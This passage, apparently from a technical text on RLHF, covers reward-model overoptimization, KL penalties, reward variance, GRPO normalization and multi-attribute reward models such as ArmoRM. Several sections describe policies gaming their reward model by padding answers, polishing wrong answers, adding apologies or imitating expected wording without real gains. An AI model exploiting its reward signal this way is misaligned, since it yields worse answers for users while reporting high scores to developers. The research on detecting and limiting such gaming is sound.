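Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same improvement, so a KL divergence of 6 indicates a different amount of optimization for each method. When Gao and colleagues plotted ground-truth reward against proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak ground-truth reward.

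The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and scores for single prompts are much more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers according to a small proxy was "A sponge," which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the ground truth. The best of 100 described a tornado and scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the ground truth. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its ground-truth score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. The ground truth in this experiment is also an imperfect reward model, so the results show what happens when one model imitates another and leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

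### Length, apologies and other exploits

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers that are unlike the reward model's training data, and they use length as an example. Longer answers in the training data may usually be better because they contain more information, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. The policy then writes answers longer than those in the data. Past some point the extra text no longer helps the reader, but the score keeps rising. In other experiments with InstructGPT's setup, they saw optimized policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

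A reward model can learn to score longer answers higher because voters often prefer them. This helps it predict the voters' preferences, but a policy trained against it can then raise its score by writing longer answers that are no better. The same can happen with style, since some reward models tested on RM-Bench scored polished wrong answers above plain correct ones.

Penalizing length does not prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for ground truth. The formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Smaller policies relied more on length. A length correction changed how much quality the policy gained for a given KL divergence, but quality still declined and may have declined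 more, probably because length is only one of several features a policy can exploit.

Other exploits are harder to anticipate. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Exploits can also arise without training the policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a case in which a prompt change raised a "rationale alignment" score from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the expected wording, but did not improve the system's precision at identifying defects.

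### What later work confirmed and revised

Later work has found the same general pattern. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it in RLHF, in DPO and in selection among finished answers, and notes that it can begin before training completes its first pass through the data.

But ground-truth reward doesn't always rise and then fall when the reward model is imperfect. If every score is off by the same amount, for example, the error doesn't harm best-of-N. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives this example and summarizes a 2025 analysis of inference-time selection by Khalaf and colleagues. Depending on the conditions, ground-truth reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

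The main addition concerns the amount of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean law. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the value of N, up to 8,192, at which best-of-N sampling gave the highest ground-truth reward. The gain at that N closely followed a constant plus a multiple of √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

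Their theory treats the quality of answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL budget of K can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information is. The data sets a second limit, because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and give no information about any others. The expected best of 2M normal draws is at most σ√(2 log 2M) above average. The lower limit applies, so raising the KL budget helps only while the budget is below roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By this reasoning, doubling the data justifies raising the budget by only about 0.7.

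More data therefore brings steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. The exact form of the law is less certain than the general pattern. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gains and plain log M explained 99.0%, although the square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues kept 300 comparisons per prompt, so the number of prompts grew with the number of comparisons, and the main results can't separate their effects. They tested best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates KL-regularized training, but didn't train a policy.

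### Low training error, high regret

An accurate reward model may still be unsafe to optimize. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024), a theoretical paper cited by Wen and colleagues, gives this result in its subtitle: "Low training error does not guarantee low regret."

A small example is enough to show how this can happen. It adapts a model from Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, and it needs four premises:

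- Training error is an average over the data, so each answer counts in proportion to how often it appears.
- Some bad answers are rare in the data. Here they make up 1 answer in 1,000.
- The reward model overrates those answers. Good answers have a true reward of 0 and a score of 0, while bad ones have a true reward of −1 and a score of +1.
- The optimizer is strong enough to make rare answers common.

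The mean squared error is 0.001 × 2², or 0.004. Only about 1 random pair in 500 contains both a good answer and a bad one, so an accuracy test would rarely reveal the fault. But the policy with the highest average score gives only bad answers. Its ground-truth reward is −1, the lowest possible, so its regret is maximal.

The same thing can happen with any error above zero, not just 0.004, because the bad answers can be rare enough to keep the error that small and unrestricted optimization will still find them. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with three answers. The reward correlates positively with quality over the starting policy's answers, but the worst answer, which that policy gives 2% of the time, has the highest reward.

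There is a guarantee in the other direction. Once the data distribution is fixed and gives every possible answer some probability, a small enough error does ensure low regret. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound that shows how small the error has to be:

|average score − average true reward| ≤ C · √(mean squared error on the training data)

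Both averages are over the trained policy's answers. C measures how much more common the policy has made answers that were rare in the training data. It is the square root of the average of (new probability / old probability)², taken over the training data. If the policy gives only bad answers, as above, C is √1,000, or about 32, and the square root of the error is 0.063. The bound is then 2.0, which equals the gap between a score of +1 and a true reward of −1. To guarantee a gap below 0.1 for every possible policy in this example, the error would have to be 400 times smaller.

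For a language model, the guarantee is practically useless without a limit on how far the policy moves. If each token of a 100-token answer has a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. A policy that always gave that answer would have a C of about 10¹⁵, and no realistic training error is small enough to offset that.

### What the KL penalty repairs

The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it doesn't correct any scores. Tang and colleagues point out that the penalty is the same whether the reward comes from the reward model or the ground truth, so it cancels out of the difference between the two objectives. The penalty can therefore help only by keeping C small.

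In the example with 1 bad answer in 1,000, the final share of bad answers depends on β, the weight of the penalty. Under the exact solution of the RLHF objective, the share rises from 0.1% to 0.27% when β is 1, to 50% when β is about 0.145, and to 96% when β is 0.1. A strong penalty keeps the harm small, but no finite penalty makes bad answers rarer than they were at the start. The value of β at which bad answers reach 50% depends on how rare and how overrated they are, which developers don't know in advance.

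Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the ground-truth reward. The penalty acted like stopping training early, although they warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

When a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can overoptimize even at a small KL divergence from the starting policy. For example, if the starting policy's answers score above t with probability 1/t², one answer in 100 million scores above 10,000. Raising that rate to one in 1,000 increases the average score by about 20 points, at a KL divergence of only about 0.01. If the scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require a KL divergence of 200. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the starting policy's scores have heavy tails, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average score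 at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the high scores come from errors, these policies' answers may be no better than the starting policy's.

This danger seems limited for current reward models. Kwa and colleagues tested two, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found that their scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 but gain less than 0.03 points.

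Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty leads to ever better answers if the reward model's errors are light-tailed, but the proof also assumes that the errors are independent of true quality and that quality has no upper limit. They acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice. It certainly fails when a reward model overrates long, padded answers.

Correcting the scores themselves requires labels for the answers that optimization will favor. Developers often label the current policy's answers, but Dandapanthula and colleagues show that these labels can miss rare faults. Suppose the bad answers still make up 0.1% of the total and consist of 100 different texts, and each label corrects the score of only one text. According to their theorem, even with 71,000 labels on the starting policy's answers, a policy trained with β = 0.1 would very probably still give bad answers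 more than 70% of the time. Their alternative, envelope sampling, collects labels on answers from a policy already optimized against the flawed scores, giving extra weight to its rarer answers. With this method, about 1,500 labels would very probably correct the score of every bad answer.

The method assumes that the true reward lies within a certain distance of the current scores, an assumption developers usually can't check. In experiments on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy, it reduced exploitation of flawed scores, but the same correction did not when it was based on the starting policy's answers.

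Another approach is to repeat RLHF in rounds with fresh comparisons. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a total distance d into k rounds adds b · d · log k to the final ground-truth reward, if their formula for reinforcement learning holds within each round with the same constants. Fresh labels therefore help most when b, which represents the harm from overoptimization, is largest. They don't recover the part of the gain lost to independent noise, and each round requires more labeling and another training run.

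## Reward variance: why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Training against a reward model can lead to overoptimization, but it can also fail because the policy barely changes. This happens when all the answers the policy is likely to write get nearly the same score, even if the scores rank them perfectly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues traced the problem to low reward variance.

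### What accuracy leaves out

Reward variance measures how widely a reward model's scores spread over a policy's answers to a prompt:

reward variance = average of [r(x, y) − average score]²

Both averages are over answers sampled from the policy, so likely answers count for more. The variance also equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two sampled answers. Accuracy depends only on which of two answers scores higher, while variance depends on how far apart the scores are.

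Suppose a policy gives three answers to a prompt equally often and almost never gives a fourth. Two reward models score them as follows:

| Answer | Chance of being sampled | True quality | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | about 1/3 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| Second | about 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.0 |
| Third | about 1/3 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Fourth | almost 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Model A ranks all six pairs correctly, while model B reverses the first two answers, so its accuracy is 83%. Both models' scores run from −1 to 1, but under model A nearly all of that range is the gap between the fourth answer and the rest. Over the answers the policy actually writes, the reward variance is about 0.00007 under model A and 0.19 under model B.

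A language model computes a number called a logit for each option and converts the logits into probabilities with a function called the softmax. If each whole answer has its own logit, policy-gradient training changes that logit at a rate of

probability of the answer × (its score − the average score)

For the third answer, which is the best, this is 1/3 × (1.00 − 0.99), or about 0.0033, under model A. Under model B it is 1/3 × (1.0 − 0.4) = 0.2, 60 times as large. Model B's mistake does some harm, because training lowers the second answer's logit twice as fast as the first answer's. But with the effects on all the answers combined, the policy's average true quality still rises 40 times as fast at first under model B.

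With a KL penalty, model A also limits the final policy. If β is 0.05, the best policy under model A gives the third answer only 40% of the time, because the penalty outweighs the small differences in score. Under model B, the best policy gives the third answer almost always.

Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so low variance doesn't affect it. Picking the higher-scoring of two sampled answers gives an average quality of 0.72 with model A and 0.61 with model B. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N.

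### A lower bound on training time

The first of their three main theorems covers any policy that writes one token at a time and uses a softmax to get each token's probability, as language models do. It assumes that scores lie between −1 and 1, and that training follows the exact gradient in very small steps. Let V be the reward variance for the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is then at least

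constant × V^(−1/3)

The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient shrinks toward zero as the reward variance does. When the variance is low, likely answers score close to the average, so they contribute little to the gradient. Unlikely answers may score far from the average, but they also contribute little because their probability is low.

When the variance is low, the gradient starts small and cannot grow quickly. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives, which control how fast the gradient changes, are also small. The policy's weights therefore stay near their starting values for a long time. Because the policy hardly changes, the average of any reward over its answers also changes little, so the bound applies to the ground-truth reward as well as to the reward model's scores.

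If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises tenfold, with or without a KL penalty. This is only a lower bound, so the slowdown can be larger. The bound's constant shrinks with the square of the maximum answer length and depends on how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights. The formula therefore can't predict how many steps a training run will take.

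### An accurate reward model that trains slowly

The second theorem compares two reward models for the same policy. It assumes a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable logit for every possible answer to every prompt. Unlike a real language model, such a policy doesn't generalize from training on one answer to similar answers.

For any starting policy, Razin and colleagues construct a perfectly accurate reward model that ranks all the answers correctly but keeps their scores within a range narrower than 1/T, where T can be arbitrarily large. The reward variance is then at most 1/T², and the time needed for a given gain in ground-truth reward grows at least in proportion to T.

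The other reward model gives one good answer a score of 1 and ranks the rest in the wrong order, with scores near zero. If there are 1,000 possible answers, it ranks at most 0.2% of the pairs correctly. Yet training time has a fixed upper limit, roughly proportional to 1 divided by the good answer's starting probability, provided that the KL penalty is not too strong. The good answer scores far above the others, and mistakes in ranking those others hardly matter because they all score below the policy's average.

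A more general version of the theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy. At nearly every level, some reward models train a policy quickly and others train it slowly. The theorem proves that some accurate reward models train a policy slowly, but it doesn't show how common they are in practice.

### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance is computed over a particular policy's answers, so the same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another. The third theorem, which also assumes tabular policies, shows that which of two reward models teaches faster can therefore depend on the policy being trained.

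Suppose opportunity cost can be explained well with either a story about a student's weekend or a graph. One reward model gives the story 1 and everything else −1, and another does the same for the graph. If a policy writes the story 20% of the time and the graph once in 10,000 answers, the reward variance is 0.64 under the first reward model and 0.0004 under the second. The preferred answer's logit rises 1,600 times as fast under the first. If the two probabilities are swapped, it rises 1,600 times as fast under the second. The theorem holds even if the two policies start with the same average ground-truth reward, so the reversal doesn't depend on one policy being better than the other.

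No single ranking of reward models can therefore be right for every policy, although benchmarks such as RewardBench produce one. The argument may also explain why Malik and colleagues got poor results when they trained a policy with reward models from another lineage. Later work supports measuring reward models under training conditions. Shang and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on the prompts used to train the policy predicted the policy's improvement markedly better than its accuracy on RewardBench 2 did.

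Variance also changes during training, so its starting value can be misleading. In an example from Shang and colleagues, a policy finds the best answer sooner if a mediocre answer is wrongly scored −1 instead of its true value of 0.8. If the policy starts out giving the best answer 1% of the time, the mediocre one 91% and bad ones 8%, the variance is 0.24 under the true rewards and only 0.04 under the faulty ones. But under the true rewards, the policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time, so the variance collapses.

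### Six reward models for one policy

Language models don't satisfy the assumptions of these theorems exactly, because they aren't tabular and their developers estimate gradients from a few sampled answers. Razin and colleagues therefore tested the predictions on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, after supervised fine-tuning. They used ArmoRM as the ground truth to relabel the preference pairs in UltraFeedback, and kept 80% of the data for training reward models and 20% for training the policy.

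They trained five reward models, varying the share of prompts whose pairs came from the policy's own answers and using UltraFeedback's original answers for the rest. They built a sixth by multiplying the ground truth's scores by 0.001 on half of the policy's training prompts. This preserves the order of the answers to each prompt but leaves almost no signal on that half. To put the reward models on a common scale, they sampled 10 answers to each of 500 prompts and rescaled each model's 5,000 scores to have mean 0 and variance 1.

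| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained the policy against each reward model with RLOO. Training on the perfectly accurate model with low variance raised the ground-truth reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, even training on the ground truth brought less improvement than training on one of the imperfect reward models.

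After one epoch, the gain in ground-truth reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. The best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94, was the average of reward variance and accuracy, where accuracy combines the policy's own answers and UltraFeedback's. In the training software, a full pass through the prompts takes two epochs, so these figures describe a very early stage of training.

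These correlations also come from just six reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to have high accuracy and low variance. That model helps make the correlation between accuracy and improvement negative, and they note that this correlation isn't always negative. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.83 runs from about 0.07 to 0.98.

The replications all used a smaller Pythia model and gave weaker results for reward variance alone. The table shows correlations with the gain in ground-truth reward after one epoch.

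| Experiment | Variance | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.51 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | −0.07 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, scores rescaled differently | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, different ground truth | 0.39 | −0.18 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | −0.51 | 0.29 |

Variance was much better at predicting how fast the reward model's own score would rise (correlations from 0.66 to 0.98). This fits the theory, in which variance determines how fast the policy can move and accuracy determines whether it moves in a useful direction. The combined measure did well in four of the five experiments. In the last one, the five trained reward models had nearly the same variance (0.69 to 0.76), so variance could explain little of the difference between them.

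### What the variance figures include

After rescaling, each reward model's scores had a total variance of 1 over all 5,000 answers, so its reward variance is also the share of that total variance that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. For the ground truth, this share is about a quarter. The other three quarters come from differences between prompts, which RLOO cancels out by comparing answers to the same prompt.

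A reward model can therefore have low variance on this scale because its average score differs greatly from prompt to prompt, even if it separates the answers to each prompt fairly well. Razin and colleagues trained their own reward models with the squared-score penalty, which reduces these differences. This may partly explain why an imperfect reward model initially outperformed the ground truth. When they instead rescaled by the typical spread within a prompt, the link between variance and the gain in ground-truth reward weakened from 0.41 to 0.28 for the same Pythia-1B reward models, though the general pattern remained.

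*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes language-model judges whose scores agree well with reference scores overall, mainly because they track differences between prompts, but only weakly indicate which answer to a given prompt is best. The paper infers that such scores would slow policy training, but it did not test this by training a policy.

### Accuracy over longer training

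The advantage of an inaccurate reward model that teaches quickly can be temporary. When Razin and colleagues trained for longer, the ground-truth reward of policies trained on imperfect reward models leveled off sooner than that of policies trained directly on the ground truth, and sometimes it fell. Policies trained on accurate reward models also typically reached a given ground-truth reward at a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy.

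Accuracy on the policy's own answers mattered most. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback answers but not on the policy's own answers produced poor policies and tended to cause overoptimization. Developers often stop training after a few epochs, which favors reward models that produce fast early gains, but a reward model's errors can do more harm in a long training run.

### Four public reward models and six policies

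Razin and colleagues also used four publicly available reward models to train six policies, for two epochs each. The table gives the average gain in ground-truth reward over three runs. Its columns list the reward models from highest to lowest RewardBench score (90.9, 88.4, 74.5 and 65.4).

| Starting policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
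| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

A different reward model came first on each of the three smallest policies, as the third theorem would suggest. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly the best for the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B but had the lowest gain for the Instruct version of the same model. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which has the highest RewardBench score, came first on all three larger policies, although its lead on the last was within the variation between runs. The best reward model can depend on the policy, but these results don't suggest that the ranking changes completely from one policy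 to the next.

RM-Gemma-2B had high variance but low accuracy. Its variance was the highest for all six policies, and it ranked 64% to 68% of the policies' own answers correctly, compared with 70% to 76% for the other three reward models. Training with it always produced the largest rise in its own score, but it led to the smallest gain in ground-truth reward for four of the policies and the second smallest for the other two.

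A developer can make the same measurements before training. Sampling 10 answers from the policy for each of 500 prompts and scoring them with the reward model gives an estimate of the reward variance, at a small fraction of the cost of a training run. Measuring accuracy on those answers also requires preference labels, which cost more.

### Does GRPO's rescaling solve the problem?

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt, so small gaps between scores produce updates as large as big gaps do. In the example with three likely answers, the best answer's advantage becomes 1.22 under model A and 1.39 under model B. The 60-fold difference almost disappears, and because model A ranks the answers correctly, the policy's average true quality now rises about 30% faster under model A than under model B.

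*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards as an adaptive step size. If a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the standard deviation is 0.5 on a prompt that the policy gets right half the time and about 0.1 on one it gets right 1% of the time. Relative to the raw rewards, GRPO therefore takes steps about five times as large on the second prompt, where the gradient would otherwise be weak.

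However, a learned reward model's scores contain noise, and the division magnifies that too. Four answers that score 0.500, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.501 get the same GRPO advantages as four that score 0, 0, 0 and 1. The update is equally large whether the 0.001 difference reflects quality or chance. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the error in GRPO's gradient estimate has a lower bound inversely proportional to the reward variance, if everything else stays the same.

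*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of answers when training used a Bradley-Terry-style reward, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes the same problem in image generation. Two widely used image reward models give almost identical scores to different images for the same prompt, so GRPO optimizes for tiny, spurious differences, and the scores keep rising while the images get worse.

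The form of the scores can also affect how much they vary within a group. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train a policy to answer science questions, with a language model judging each answer against a list of criteria. One judge had 8 billion parameters and wrote a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. The other had 1.7 billion parameters and a trained layer on top of its hidden states, which gave the probability that the answer met each criterion. Training raised the policy's score on the criteria from 0.232 to 0.643 with the smaller judge and to 0.594 with the larger one.

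Probabilities may have helped because they can distinguish two answers that would get the same yes-or-no verdicts. But the smaller judge was also more accurate on a fixed set of answers, so accuracy alone could explain the difference.

The best reward model also depended on the policy when Razin and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with GRPO. GRM-Gemma-2-2B was clearly the best for the fine-tuned Pythia-1B, while GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was the best for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. These runs used only the public reward models, so they don't show how well GRPO would have worked with the perfectly accurate model with low variance.

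Shang and colleagues also found that a policy can get stuck on mediocre answers under GRPO. They trained a small Qwen model on prompts with two requirements and gave half a point for each requirement met. When one requirement was much easier at the start, the policy sometimes learned only that one. Rewarding only answers that met both could help it learn both faster.

### Raising variance without adding noise

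Multiplying every score by a constant raises the variance but doesn't fix the problem. Razin and colleagues explain that when variance is low, noise can dominate the estimated gradient, and larger scores magnify the noise along with the signal. In preliminary experiments, rescaling did not change the trends. Under GRPO, a constant multiplier cancels out. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), which studies agents trained with an extra reward for predictions, reports that training collapsed at every weight tested for that reward, across a tenfold range.

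A more promising method is to train the reward model on the policy's own answers. In the Pythia-2.8B experiment, a reward model trained only on pairs of the policy's answers produced twice the reward variance of one trained on none. It was about 7 points more accurate on the policy's answers, but 13 points less accurate on UltraFeedback answers. The effect on variance disappeared when Razin and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy on UltraFeedback, probably because its answers then resembled those in the reward model's training data. They also suggest training reward models to score chosen answers further above rejected ones, but they did not test this.

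Other researchers keep the reward model and choose prompts on which its scores vary. *MMR1* (2025), on models that reason about images and text, proves that a prompt's reward variance sets a lower limit on the expected progress from training on it, and uses variance to select prompts. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) applies a related idea to DPO and related methods. Training on the 10% of prompts with the most varied preferences gave a 37.0% win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, compared with a peak of 36.5% for training on the full dataset. The half-point difference is too small to show that the policy is better, but the selected prompts gave about the same result with less than a sixth of the data.

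A fixed set of prompts can become less useful as the policy improves, because answers that once varied in quality may all meet the criteria. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) adapts the prompts to the current policy so that the policy's answers still receive different scores. It also describes an earlier system, DR Tulu, that keeps revising the criteria during training for the same reason.

Selecting reward models for variance alone could favor those that give equally good answers different scores. If "red" and "green" are equally good answers to a question about the colors of the rainbow, any gap between their scores adds variance but no useful information. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) finds that such gaps are common. The paper groups similar scores and treats them as equal, which removes some of the spread. On RewardBench 2, this improved every tested reward model's result on a measure that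 combines how well the model separates good answers from bad ones and how rarely it separates equally good ones. The measure treats two scores as equal if they differ by less than 10% of the spread within a batch, and the paper acknowledges that the right tolerance depends on how the training algorithm uses the scores.

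## Structured heads: separate scores for attributes or steps

A scalar head gives one score for the whole answer, so a score of 2.0 doesn't show whether the answer was accurate, polite or just long. Structured heads output several scores, such as one for each attribute (correctness or verbosity, for example) or one for each step of a solution. Policy training still has to maximize a single total, so a structured head needs a rule for combining its scores.

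Attribute scores let developers see why an answer scored well and change how much each attribute counts without collecting new labels. Step scores address credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of a long answer made the result good or bad.

### Attribute scores trained on ratings

The simplest attribute head consists of several scalar heads side by side, so five attributes add only about 20,000 weights to Llama 3.1 8B. The training data are ratings of single answers, for example from 0 to 4, and the loss is the squared error summed over the attributes:

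loss = Σ (predicted score − rating)²

Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this regression loss leaves no arbitrary offset between prompts, so a 3 for a soup recipe should mean the same as a 3 for an explanation of opportunity cost. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends regression models for filtering a dataset by a fixed threshold. In that paper, the regression scores mostly stayed within the 0–4 range of the ratings, while the best Bradley-Terry model's scores on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.7.

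Collecting good ratings takes a lot of labor. *HelpSteer* (2023) had contractors rate about 37,000 answers on five attributes, with one annotator per answer. Its successor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), used about 1,000 annotators, with at least three per answer, and discarded about half of the annotations, which left 21,362 rated answers. The extra care produced a better reward model. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model scored 88.8% on RewardBench when trained on HelpSteer2 and 66.1% when trained on the larger original dataset.

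For each attribute, the table shows how well annotators agreed after this filtering (1 is perfect and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), how closely its scores followed the helpfulness scores, and its weight in the combined score.

| Attribute | Agreement | Correlation with helpfulness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.79 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Correctness | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Coherence | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
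| Complexity | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Verbosity | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0 |

The weights are somewhat arbitrary. Suppose answer A gets 3 for helpfulness and 4 for correctness, answer B gets 4 and 3, and both get 4 for coherence. A wins by 6.95 to 6.80, but swapping the helpfulness and correctness weights would make B win by the same margin. Wang, Dong and colleagues chose the weights that best separated chosen from rejected answers on RewardBench prompts, so RewardBench is no longer an independent test of the combined score.

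In this dataset the choice matters less than it seems, because helpfulness and correctness nearly always rise and fall together. The published correlations imply that the weighted sum of the ratings correlates at 0.95 or higher with helpfulness alone, so the sum adds little information beyond a single helpfulness rating.

### ArmoRM: weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed weights are too rigid for a general assistant, because safety should count heavily when someone asks about explosives and hardly at all when they ask for help with algebra. ArmoRM, the reward model that several experiments above used as ground truth, chooses its weights separately for each prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built it in two stages in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*.

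ArmoRM starts from an existing Bradley-Terry reward model based on Llama 3 8B. It keeps the transformer frozen and replaces the scalar head with a linear layer that has 19 outputs, fitted to ratings from eight datasets. The outputs score attributes such as helpfulness, honesty, safety, verbosity and the readability of code. Because the datasets use different scales, all ratings are converted to numbers between 0 and 1. No dataset covers all 19 attributes, so the loss for each answer includes only the attributes rated for that answer. Some attributes appear twice under similar names. For example, ArmoRM predicts one helpfulness score based on HelpSteer, where human annotators gave the ratings, and another based on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 gave them using different criteria.

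The second stage adds a gate, a small neural network that reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt and returns 19 nonnegative weights that sum to 1. To train the gate, Wang, Xiong and colleagues froze everything else and minimized the Bradley-Terry loss on preference pairs from ten datasets. Both stages need little compute, since the first runs on a CPU and the second on one GPU.

Most of the 19 scores tended to be higher for longer answers, and weights that can't be negative would pass that bias on to the total. ArmoRM therefore subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute before combining them:

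R(x, y) = Σ gᵢ(x) · [rᵢ(x, y) − λᵢ · r_verbosity(x, y)]

Here rᵢ is the score for attribute i and gᵢ is its weight. The constant λᵢ is set so that the adjusted score has no rank correlation with verbosity across the answers in UltraFeedback. Suppose a concise answer scores 0.70 for helpfulness and 0.40 for verbosity, while a padded one scores 0.75 and 0.70. If λ is 0.3, their adjusted helpfulness scores are 0.58 and 0.54, so the concise answer now ranks higher.

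The correction works only on average and for answers like those in UltraFeedback. For some prompts a longer answer is better, and a policy in training may write longer answers than any in that dataset.

For any one prompt, ArmoRM is equivalent to a scalar head, even though it has 19 outputs. Each output is a weighted sum of the hidden state's components, and the gate combines the outputs using weights that depend only on the prompt. The final score is therefore also a weighted sum of those components, with weights that change from prompt to prompt but are the same for every answer to a given prompt. Like a scalar head, ArmoRM can't represent cyclic preferences. One advantage of this design is that the policy can't exploit the gate, because it doesn't control the prompt.

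ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, with the benchmark's older test sets counted at half weight. The Bradley-Terry model listed as the source of its transformer scored 83.6, and a reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. Most of ArmoRM's improvement over the Bradley-Terry model was on difficult chat pairs (from 65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (from 86.4 to 97.3). However, ArmoRM was also trained on a lot of additional data, including 80,000 pairs derived from step-by-step labels for mathematics. Wang, Xiong and colleagues didn't train a scalar head on the same data or compare the gate with fixed weights, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from the structure.

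ArmoRM was only average for training policies in the experiment with blind votes. Its scores lie much closer together than those of a typical scalar head. *reward-lens* (2026) compared it with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and found that the scores of two answers typically differ by 0.02 to 0.10 with ArmoRM and by 4 to 10 with Skywork. If two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, a gap of 0.05 makes the optimal policy favor the higher-scoring answer by only 1.6 to 1. A developer who replaces one reward model with the other therefore has to rescale the scores or change β.

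### What the attributes add

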